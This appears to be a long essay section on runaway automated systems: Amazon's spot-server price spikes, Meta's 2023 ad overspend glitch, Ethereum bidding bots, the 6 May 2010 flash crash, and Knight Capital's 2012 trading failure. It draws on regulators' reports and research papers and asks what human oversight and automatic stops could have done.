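Early advice was to bid only slightly above the regular price. In *Gaming the Amazon Spot Market*, Boutelle (2009) suggested bidding $0.12 an hour for a server that regularly cost $0.10 and was then going for about $0.03. At worst, the customer would pay two cents an hour more than the regular price. Two years later, Boutelle wrote that almost every class of server had spiked to more than ten times its retail price within a few months.

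The most extreme of these spikes, in September 2011, reached $999.99 an hour. Miller (2011), in *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market*, reports Amazon's explanation that a sudden rise in demand for one type of server used up the spare capacity. One customer had placed a number of bids at $999.99 to avoid interruption, and the price rose to that level. In the auction described above, this would happen if the customer had more bids than there were servers left and so was bidding against itself.

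It is unclear whether anyone paid that price. The hosting company Otava (2012) wrote that the high bidder paid close to $1,000 an hour, but it was a competitor of Amazon's and gave no evidence. A customer whose server was still running would have owed the spot price under Amazon's rules. But at least by 2015, Amazon set the charge for each hour by the price at the start of that hour, so customers could have avoided being charged for a short spike.

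Other customers lost their servers because they had bid too low. SEOmoz, a company that sold search-marketing software, had bid about $2 an hour for most of the servers behind its web crawler. Howard (2011), writing for the company, says it lost half of these servers one Friday evening when the price reached $2, and the rest three hours later at $2.51. Some features were unavailable for days. Miller connects SEOmoz with the $999.99 spike, but Howard mentions no price above $2.51.

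Howard concluded that the company should have bid at least $3. This suggests that prices could spiral upward slowly as people, rather than programs, raise their bids. Customers who lose their servers at one price bid above it next time, which makes a higher spike possible. But Howard also proposed spreading the servers over several locations and renting some at fixed prices, so that the company could tolerate losing an auction. Amazon gave similar advice.

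Customers could also learn less from their price records than it seemed. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues analysed 64 price histories from late 2009 to July 2010 and concluded that real bids had rarely set the price. In the main period they studied, prices appeared to come from a reserve price that changed randomly about 98 percent of the time. A customer who saw months of low prices could infer that servers had been plentiful, but not how high the other bids were. Prices may later have become more responsive to bids, so this finding may not describe the market at the time of the spike.

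Amazon did not disclose how it chose the number of servers to sell, which makes it harder to tell whether anything was being optimized. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues note that a seller in such an auction may reduce the supply after seeing the bids in order to raise more money. If 50 customers bid $1,000 for 100 servers, selling 50 at the reserve price brings in $25 an hour, while selling only 49 brings in $49,000. An optimizer that set supply to maximize revenue would find that option immediately. These sources do not show that Amazon did this, and its own explanation was a shortage of servers.

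### How Amazon repaired the auction

Amazon first tried to persuade customers to bid differently, including through a video. In December 2013 it set a default maximum bid of four times the regular price, in an email that Simpson (2013) reproduces in *Amazon Web Services Puts Cap On Spot Instance Pricing*. Customers could bid up to $3.60 an hour for a server that normally cost $0.90. They could apply for a higher limit, but not to avoid interruptions.

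In the example with 101 bidders, a bid limit of $4 would reduce the hourly bill from $100,000 to $400, but bidders would still have a reason to bid high. Using prices from 2015, when the limit was ten times the regular price, Sharma, Irwin and Shenoy found in *How Not to Bid the Cloud* that customers could bid the maximum without penalty, as long as they watched the spot price and moved to a regular server when that became cheaper.

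This resembles an AI's search for the nearest unblocked strategy, except that customers did the searching. When Amazon banned bids of $1,000, the closest remaining option was to bid the maximum. This was much less harmful because Amazon had limited the size of bids, which had caused the damage. But if everyone bids the maximum, bids no longer show which customers need the servers most.

In 2017, six years after the $999.99 spike, Amazon changed the pricing system itself. Chelupati and Pary announced on Amazon's blog that prices would now adjust slowly over days and weeks, and that customers would no longer need to study old prices to decide on a bid. This looks like the ordinary engineering that the operations-research view describes, although the first major repair came more than two years after the spike.

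### Meta's advertising auctions

Customers in the server auction chose their own maximum bids, but advertisers on Facebook often leave the bidding to software run by its owner, Meta. They set a daily budget and a goal, such as sales, and the software bids for advertising space. Budget-pacing software generally lowers an advertiser's bids when the budget is being spent too fast and raises them when it is being spent too slowly, so that the money lasts all day. If the software miscalculates how much it should have spent by a given hour, it will bid too much or too little.

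Meta's advertising system malfunctioned on Sunday, 23 April 2023, starting at 1am Pacific time, according to the Meta status page quoted in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023). According to MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch*, the fault squeezed the day's advertising into the morning, and some advertisers spent their whole budgets within a few hours.

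Software that spends advertising budgets too early raises prices. Suppose 100 advertisers have a budget of $240 each, and Facebook can show their advertisements 2.4 million times, spread evenly over 24 hours. If they spend all their money evenly over the day, they pay $10 per thousand views. If the software tries to spend it all in the first six hours, when only 600,000 views are available, the price rises to $40 per thousand. Each advertiser stays within its budget but gets a quarter of the usual views.

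During a Facebook advertising glitch, about 36 percent of the 3,000 advertisers in data from the analytics firm Varos paid at least double their normal price per thousand views, and another third saw significant increases. The firm's chief executive compared the result to a bidding war. Some buyers reported increases of 200 to 500 percent, according to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*.

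Meta and its customers disagreed about whether the software had also exceeded budgets. Meta allows its system to spend up to 25 percent more than a daily budget, and a spokesperson saw no sign that it had exceeded that margin, according to gHacks' *Meta's ad system glitch leads to overspending fury* (2023). But Gizmodo reported charges above the limits that advertisers had set. Silicon Republic reported that the data firm Triple Whale found spending in a sample of about 2,300 US shops was 147 percent higher than on a typical Sunday. That figure fits Meta's account only if the shops normally spent about half their budgets, which may be true of some advertisers but seems low for an average.

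This time, advertisers paid the absurd price. Meta's software placed the bids, ran the auctions and charged them without anyone having to approve each purchase. An advertiser asleep on Sunday morning could lose the day's budget before looking at the account.

Meta was slow to refund advertisers. AdExchanger's *How Meta has or hasn’t responded to a major account overspend error* quotes a 2 May statement from Meta that some accounts would receive compensation. The article's guess at the total misspent was tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. Payments began on 12 May. Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Bug in Facebook Ads* quotes a Bloomberg report that the amounts were inconsistent and that no one could tell why some businesses got more back than others. Many smaller advertisers complained of longer waits, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending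 glitch*.

Meta's advertising system optimizes, since it chooses advertisements and bids in pursuit of a goal. If a wrong estimate of the time available made very high bids look like the best way to use a budget, the failure was an exploited model error. It could equally have been a bug in the code that carried out the bids. Meta called it a "technical issue", which fits both explanations.

### Bots that bid for a known prize

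Bidding programs can also raise each other's bids quickly without reaching absurd prices. Daian and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, studied trading bots on Ethereum, a blockchain where users can offer a higher fee to put their transactions ahead of others. When an asset has different prices on two exchanges, a bot can profit by buying on the cheaper one and selling on the other. Only the first bot to trade gets the profit, so rival bots bid up the fee.

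If two such bots each raise the other's bid by 12 percent, each full round multiplies the bid by about 1.25, close to the multiplier for the two booksellers. But if the trade is worth $500, neither bot would profit from bidding $501. The winner might pay a fee that would look absurd for an ordinary transaction, but the trade would be worth more than the fee. The booksellers' programs had no estimate of what the book was worth, so they had no point at which to stop.

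## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company set a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. Like the booksellers' programs, it had no price limit. Ten minutes later, prices across the US stock market were falling faster than most traders could follow.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was already down 3.9 percent for the day at 2:40pm New York time. Around 2:46 it was down 9.2 percent, according to slides that staff of the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month. It then recovered quickly and closed down only about 3 percent for the day.

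The SEC regulates share trading in the United States, and the CFTC regulates futures trading. Their staffs published the official explanation of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

### A program that ignored the price

A stock-index future is a contract whose value follows a stock index. Investors can use it to bet on the whole market, or protect themselves against a fall, without trading shares in hundreds of companies. The most heavily traded was the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 index of large American firms and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. One contract was worth about $55,000.

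Investors were nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 the Dow had fallen about 2.5 percent, and the E-mini had lost much of its liquidity, meaning the amount traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. According to MarketWatch's summary, the buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 the fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The company used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and decides when to send them. This one was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands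 in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next.

That setting would have been fairly cautious on an ordinary day. In the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 2.4 million contracts a day, or 5,900 a minute, according to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same title). At 9 percent of that volume, the sale would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes, but on 6 May it took about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume.

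High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly, bought much of what was sold early on and built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. At 2:41 they began selling too, and within four minutes they had sold about 2,000 contracts and the price had dropped 3 percent. With few other buyers, they then traded contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves, which the regulators' staff called a "hot-potato" effect. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

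By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's total. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, an average of 2,600 a minute. At that rate it would have used up the remaining buy orders in less than half a minute, even with no other sellers.

### Why volume was a poor guide to liquidity

A seller who limits its sales to a small, fixed share of trading volume assumes that a busy market has plenty of buyers. That is usually reasonable, but volume includes purchases by many buyers who may not want to keep what they buy. Suppose a contract passes from the fund company through three high-frequency traders in turn to a pension fund. The exchange records four trades, but only the pension fund has taken the contract off the market. If the pension fund doesn't buy, the traders can keep selling the contract to one another, and volume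 rises while liquidity disappears.

This seems to be what happened on 6 May. During the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, according to a 2014 draft of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues. But the buy orders waiting for the E-mini had fallen to about $58 million at the worst point.

The program also counted its own sales, and any resales that followed, as part of the volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economist's blog post from the day after the staff report, points out that selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. Kyle's lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, also conclude that the hot-potato trading sped up the sale and probably increased its effect on the price.

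An illustration with invented numbers gives an idea of how strong this loop could be. Suppose other traders exchange *X* contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and each contract the program sells prompts *k* further contracts of trading. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, the total volume is *X* + (1 + *k*)*s*, so in the next minute the program sells

0.09*X* + 0.09(1 + *k*)*s*.

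The loop gain is therefore 0.09(1 + *k*). If it is below 1, the rate of selling settles at 0.09*X* / (1 − 0.09(1 + *k*)). The table shows the results if *X* is 10,000 and the program has 75,000 contracts to sell.

| Further trades per contract (*k*) | Loop gain | Selling settles at | Share of outside volume | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 a minute | 9.9% | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1,957 a minute | 19.6% | 40 minutes |
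| 12 | 1.17 | no limit | no limit | 10 minutes |

With *k* at 5, the program sells almost twice as many contracts a minute as with *k* at 0. Because the resales have raised the total volume, the program is still selling exactly 9 percent of it, and anyone who checked whether it was following its instructions would have found nothing wrong. Once *k* passes about 10.1, the loop gain exceeds 1 and the selling accelerates until the program runs out of contracts.

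In a real market *k* would change from minute to minute, and the illustration leaves out price. The speed of the actual sale also does not prove that the loop was strong. If frightened investors had raised the volume eightfold on their own, the program would have sold eight times as fast without any feedback.

The program seems to have kept roughly to its target of 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. High-frequency traders exchanged nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the volume, so the total was about 420,000. The program's 35,000 contracts were therefore at most about 8 percent of all trading since 2:32. Its share would fall slightly below 9 percent while volume was rising, because each minute's target was based on the minute before.

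### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic stop, called Stop Logic, halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange used it to deal with chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. A falling price triggers some of these orders, and the resulting sales push the price lower and trigger more.

Stop Logic pauses trading if such a chain would move the price outside a set range. The E-mini's range was 6 index points in either direction, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, or a little over half a percent at that day's prices. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not execute them. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it did at the start of each day.

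Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 2:55 the E-mini had returned to its level before the crash, according to Aldrich and colleagues. The program was still selling during most of this recovery. Between the pause and about 2:51, it sold its last 40,000 contracts at more than 7,000 a minute, nearly three times its earlier rate, yet the price rose. Fast selling by this program was therefore not enough to cause a crash without a shortage of buyers, and by then the buyers had come back.

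It is less clear that the pause brought traders back. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 and trades like a share, reached the market later and later during the crash. When the delay got to 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders who had stopped trusting the prices on their screens may have returned once they could tell which were old.

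Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary before the labels could be corrected. The regulators' staff did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash. A rebound was also fairly likely even without a pause, because the price had dropped steeply with no news to justify it. The pause probably helped, since the price turned within seconds of it, but a single event isn't enough to show how much.

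### Shares at a penny and at $100,000

Trouble in individual shares continued after the E-mini recovered. Many firms that normally stood ready to trade them had programmed their systems to stop automatically, and the sudden fall in prices triggered these stops at about 2:45. Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading. According to the summary in MarketWatch, they worried that their data were wrong, that their systems could not handle the volume, and that the exchanges might later cancel some trades. Because so many types of security had fallen at once, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

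Some firms reduced the amounts they offered to buy and sell, and a significant number withdrew from the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but they could follow only some of the shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Each firm had sensible reasons for pulling back, but together they removed the buyers that other traders relied on. Sell orders kept arriving, many of them from small investors' stop orders. Firms that usually bought shares directly from small investors began sending those investors' sell orders to the exchanges instead.

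Some of these orders were matched with "stub quotes". Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, but they could meet this duty with prices that nobody was supposed to accept, such as a penny to buy and $100,000 to sell. If a customer had asked to sell at whatever price was available, and every serious buyer had gone, the exchange sold the shares for a penny. Stub quotes, like the $999.99 bids for Amazon's servers, were extreme prices at which nobody expected to trade.

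Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, according to an account that Aldrich and colleagues quote. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

Over 98 percent of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, across over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 percent away from it. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, which oversees American brokers, agreed to cancel all of these trades.

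The cutoff was arbitrary. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not. A firm that had bought a share for $15 and resold it for $30 lost the purchase but still had to deliver the share. Fear of this was one reason firms had withdrawn. The regulators later worked with the exchanges on clearer rules for cancelling trades and on pauses in trading individual shares.

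### Whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data for testing this, with a record of every trade in the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, including which accounts had bought and sold. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that, on the three days before the crash, had traded throughout the day without building up large holdings. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. They called the rest, about 190 on a typical day, market makers, although these accounts had no formal duty to quote prices.

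For each second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with the price changes in that second and the previous 20. They then tested whether this relationship changed while the price was falling on 6 May. For high-frequency traders, only one of the price effects changed significantly, and a joint test found no significant change overall. The relationship did change for market makers. High-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34 percent before the day of the crash to 29 percent that day.

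A trading firm can follow its usual pattern and still do harm if the market has changed. On all four days, the high-frequency traders' combined holdings stayed within about 4,000 contracts. On a normal day, when they near that limit, they can sell to investors who want to keep the contracts. On 6 May they neared it while the fund company still had tens of thousands of contracts to sell, and they sold as usual. Kyle concludes that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

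High-frequency traders' ordinary trading also tends to speed up price changes, because they quickly take the last orders at a given price just before it moves. In the three days before the crash, they made 34 percent of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55 percent of those in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. The pattern on 6 May was similar. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the abstract of the published paper, they claim only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

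There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The test covers the whole fall from 2:32 to 2:45:28, so it could miss a change that lasted only for the final 15 seconds, when the hot-potato trading was at its worst. The paper is also not an independent check on the official account, because the regulators' staff based part of that account on an early version of the paper, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

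### A broken link between markets

Trade records show that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 more E-mini contracts than they bought, while those who were increasing theirs bought only about 50,000 more than they sold. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so other traders must have bought most of the remaining 30,000.

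Kirilenko and colleagues think many of these buyers were arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. The E-mini and SPY both follow the S&P 500, so if the E-mini becomes 1 percent cheaper than SPY, an arbitrageur can buy the E-mini, sell SPY and make about $530 per contract when the prices converge. Arbitrage also lets someone selling the E-mini reach people who want to buy SPY or the underlying shares. Menkveld (2017) explains that when arbitrage weakens, a large seller can reach only the buyers in one market.

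Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash* (a third paper with this title), argue that this link broke. They used order-book data sampled every 25 milliseconds and Waddell & Reed's trading records. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that prices for the same shares on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

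At the widest point, sellers were offering the E-mini for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the gap cost Waddell & Reed between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, roughly 2 to 6 percent of the sale's value. The company sold most of its contracts after the link between the two had broken, and its selling also kept the E-mini cheap while SPY recovered.

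This is hard to reconcile with part of the official account, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the E-mini and selling shares. The trade records support that account for at least part of the fall. Arbitrage may have worked at first and then failed when prices moved too fast.

If prices drifted apart before the crash, a failure of arbitrage could have helped cause it. But a gap could equally have been a symptom of the crash, because an arbitrageur who sees prices falling by more than 1 percent in 15 seconds cannot count on completing both halves of a trade at the prices on the screen. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence for a causal role as "suggestive", which seems about right for a study of one crash.

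### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao allegedly placed large orders to sell the E-mini at prices above the market and used software that kept changing them so that nobody could accept them. If other traders' programs counted these orders as real, they would greatly overestimate the number of sellers and might sell or stop buying.

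Aldrich and colleagues tested this with a record of every change in the E-mini's order book at the ten best prices on each side, timed to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, they found a growing surplus of sell orders at prices well away from the current one, as spoofing would produce. But when they looked at a range of days, they found little or no relationship between such surpluses and later price changes, and the effects they did detect were minuscule.

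Experts for the government had claimed that such surpluses significantly affect prices. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and think that the official explanation from 2010, a nervous market and one badly timed sale, is consistent with the data. They also built a simulation in which a sale of this type sets off a crash, which shows that the official explanation is possible but not that it is correct.

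The evidence does not completely rule out that Sarao helped cause the crash. Some firms' programs may have reacted to orders far from the current price, such as his, and nobody outside those firms has seen the code. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not show that he caused the crash.

### A bad instruction in a fragile market

The fund company made a mistake when it gave its program an instruction based only on volume, because it also cared about price, as any seller does. The printer factory made a similar mistake when it left the cost of faulty printers out of its objective. But the selling program followed a fixed rule that applied a percentage to the last minute's volume, and trading by other firms made the result extreme, so the failure is not an example of edge instantiation.

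A rule to stop selling after a 2 percent fall in price would have halted the program between 2:41 and 2:45, before the worst of the crash. The E-mini was at about the same price at 2:41 as at 2:32, then fell 3 percent in the next four minutes. The rule might not have prevented the crash, because other investors who were reducing their holdings sold some 45,000 more contracts than they bought between 2:32 and 2:45, and some of them would have sold anyway.

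Neither the large sale nor the nervous market seems to have been enough on its own to cause the crash. Two other single-day sales in the previous twelve months were at least as large, one of them the same company's slower sale. Aldrich and colleagues compare 6 May with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when message traffic on the exchange reached a record. Prices followed a similar path that afternoon, but without the sudden plunge and rebound.

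In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". That describes the causes fairly, although the fund company could have fixed its part of the problem by adding one line to its instructions. The other firms had no such easy fix. A high-frequency trading firm that tested its program before the crash would have seen it buy, reach its limit and sell, just as it did on 6 May. The danger came from many firms reaching their limits at once, with too few buyers left.

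People made the decisions that began the sale. Someone at the fund company chose a program that sold regardless of price, on a day when the market was already falling, and the program completed its order. A CFTC staff member told reporters that the timing was "unfortunate", according to MarketWatch. Once the plunge had started, people were too slow to do much about it. The halt at the bottom was automatic and lasted five seconds, barely long enough for a trader to notice it.

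People did more to restore the prices of individual shares. Staff at the trading firms checked their data and positions, and as they returned to the market, most shares went back to sensible prices by about 3:00. Exchange officials decided that evening which trades to cancel. None of the programs interfered with any of this. When the exchange halted the E-mini, the fund company's program and the high-frequency traders' programs all had to wait, and no one has reported that any of them attempted to bypass the halt.

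## Knight Capital's forty-five minutes of unintended trading

On 1 August 2012, a program at the trading firm Knight Capital stopped tracking what it had already bought and sold, and kept trading for about 45 minutes. The fund company's program in May 2010 sold without regard to price, but it counted its sales and stopped at 75,000 contracts.

Knight, based in Jersey City, accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares, partly for itself and partly for other brokers' customers. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled its case against Knight, gives the fullest account of the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but press reports from August 2012 agree with the main points.

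### How the router lost count

Knight sent many of its orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's systems passed it "parent" orders, such as an instruction to buy 500 shares, and SMARS sent out smaller "child" orders depending on how many shares were available.

SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an account that its author calls second- or third-hand, traders had used Power Peg to keep an order standing at a fixed price. Each time somebody accepted the order, the program sent an identical one. It used a running count of the shares traded to determine when to stop.

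In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The SEC describes this change only in words, but a simplified version shows the problem. Power Peg had originally worked like this:

```
shares_done = 0
while shares_done < shares_ordered:
    send_child_order()
    shares_done = count_shares_traded()
```

After the change, it worked like this:

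```
shares_done = count_shares_traded()
while shares_done < shares_ordered:
    send_child_order()
```

If a customer wants 500 shares and each child order buys 100, the first version stops after five child orders. The second version counts only once, before it has bought anything, so *shares_done* stays at zero. After five child orders the program still compares 0 with 500, so it keeps sending orders without limit. Another part of Knight's systems registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

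The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a program to attract small investors' orders, starting on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for it. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that determined which function SMARS ran. A "yes" activated the new function on servers with the new code, but it still activated Power Peg on any server with the old code.

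Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. (*The Knight Capital Disaster* instead describes ten servers and a faulty installation script. The SEC investigated the firm, so its version is probably more reliable.)

### Four million trades

While processing 212 customer orders, the faulty code made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 1,500 trades a second and an average of nearly 1.9 million shares per customer order.

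The orders left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It also owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies, because it had sold shares it did not have.

Trading on this scale moved prices. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight often bought at prices that its own orders had pushed up, and it then had to sell the shares, which Goldman Sachs agreed to buy at a discount. Knight first put the loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million, or about 7 percent of the value of the unwanted positions.

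Few of the trades could be undone. Under rules adopted after the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled only trades at prices at least 30 percent away from the day's opening price, in six of the 140 stocks it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable* that the new rules had helped limit the effect on other traders. Knight had to bear the loss. On 6 August a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in exchange for a majority stake, and in July 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO.

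### What Knight's staff saw

The first warning came at about 8:01am, when one of Knight's systems began sending automated e-mails in response to customers' orders for early trading. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled", and 97 of them went to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did might not have been alarmed, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003.

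After the market opened, even outsiders could see the problem. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange with its average over the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent higher in the first minute and 116 percent higher by the third, and the gap kept growing until 9:58. Exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

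Senior staff at Knight had also noticed a large position building up as the market opened. It was in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring program did not display limits, send alerts or block orders. A person had to know the limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. The program also fell behind when volume was high, so its figures were inaccurate that morning. And because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where they came from.

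Knight took on an average of about $2.5 million in unwanted positions every second. An automatic stop at the 33 Account's limit would probably have halted the trading within seconds.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still sending orders. They went through eight sets of software, according to Bloomberg News. The kind of fault was not so hard to guess. WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* reported that before Knight had explained anything, George Michaels, a former technologist at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, suggested that an algorithm had failed to register its completed trades and so had not shut off. But Knight's staff had to work out which program was responsible, and on which machines.

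In one of their attempted repairs, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made matters worse. Reverting is a natural response to trouble after an update, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* says the engineers believed the old version was sound. But the old version contained Power Peg, and orders carrying the reused flag now activated it on those seven servers too. The SEC does not say when this happened or how much it added to the loss.

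It is not clear who stopped the trading. The Wall Street Journal reported that the exchange called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes a decision to shut down at 10:15 but does not mention the exchange's part in it. Other traders were baffled by the delay. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a delay of even a minute or two would have surprised him.

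### Would an analyst in the loop have been enough?

In the printer factory, an analyst read the plan before anyone acted on it. At Knight, an analyst who read the 212 customer orders would have found nothing wrong, because the fault appeared only in the child orders. Reading four million of those at one per second would take more than six weeks of nonstop work.

According to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), until about ten years earlier most orders on US exchanges had passed by telephone and paper through several people, each of whom could notice a clerical error. The paper recommends automated checks at every step, with people overseeing the process, rather than a return to manual handling.

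Human review would have been most useful before 1 August. The SEC concluded that double-checking the installation could have averted the incident, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Both are routine precautions, and Schapiro attributed the failure to "basic technology 101 issues". This supports the operations-research view in one respect, since ordinary engineering could have prevented the failure. But Knight did not take these precautions, even though it was a large firm with plenty of reason to be careful.

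Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, are less inclined to see such failures as simple lapses. They apply the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another too quickly for people to step in. Knight's failure required an abandoned function, a counter moved in 2005, a reused flag and a missed server, a combination that would have been hard to foresee. Still, Min and Borch think that firms can reduce the risk through better practices. At Knight, catching the missed server would have been enough to prevent the failure. Perrow's theory seems more useful for explaining why the mistake became so expensive once the market opened.

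By then, staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS, even without understanding the fault. But Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to diagnose the problem first. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If Knight had disconnected SMARS when the exchange called at 9:35, it might have lost around $50 million, or less if the trading had started slowly. An alert person with clear authority to disconnect the system could therefore have prevented most of the loss, but the firm would still have lost a large sum.

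An automatic stop could have acted sooner. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it. In the 500-share example, such a check could have blocked the sixth child order without any information about Power Peg. The Chicago Fed lists other controls that might have contained the loss, including limits on the number of orders sent in a given time, the size of the firm's positions and its daily losses.

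Knight already used this kind of control to shut down some of one trading group's strategies automatically if they lost too much. It also had checks on orders before they reached SMARS, and a rule that kept an order's price within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market. But the price rule did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 customer orders. Even where the rule did apply, it would not have stopped the program from repeatedly buying the same shares at a reasonable price.

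Some people in the industry were wary of automatic stops. Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, argued that it sometimes made sense to have a "human discussion" about unusual trading first, according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”*. Unusual trading is not always a mistake, and cutting off a firm of Knight's size by accident would disrupt many customers' orders. But the exchange and Knight did discuss the trading on 1 August, and by the time it stopped, Knight had lost more than the $400 million it would need to survive.

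### An earlier error and a narrow repair

Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011. It used test data in a weekend disaster drill, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data on Monday morning. The desk's program began automatically offering to buy and sell shares at prices based on the test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight restricted the program to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after completing a trade, and added a check of the test data to the checklist for such exercises. These changes look sensible, and the second was an automatic stop, but they covered only the system that had failed. According to the SEC, Knight did not ask whether it had enough controls to prevent wrong orders from any of its systems, and it responded to earlier incidents with changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

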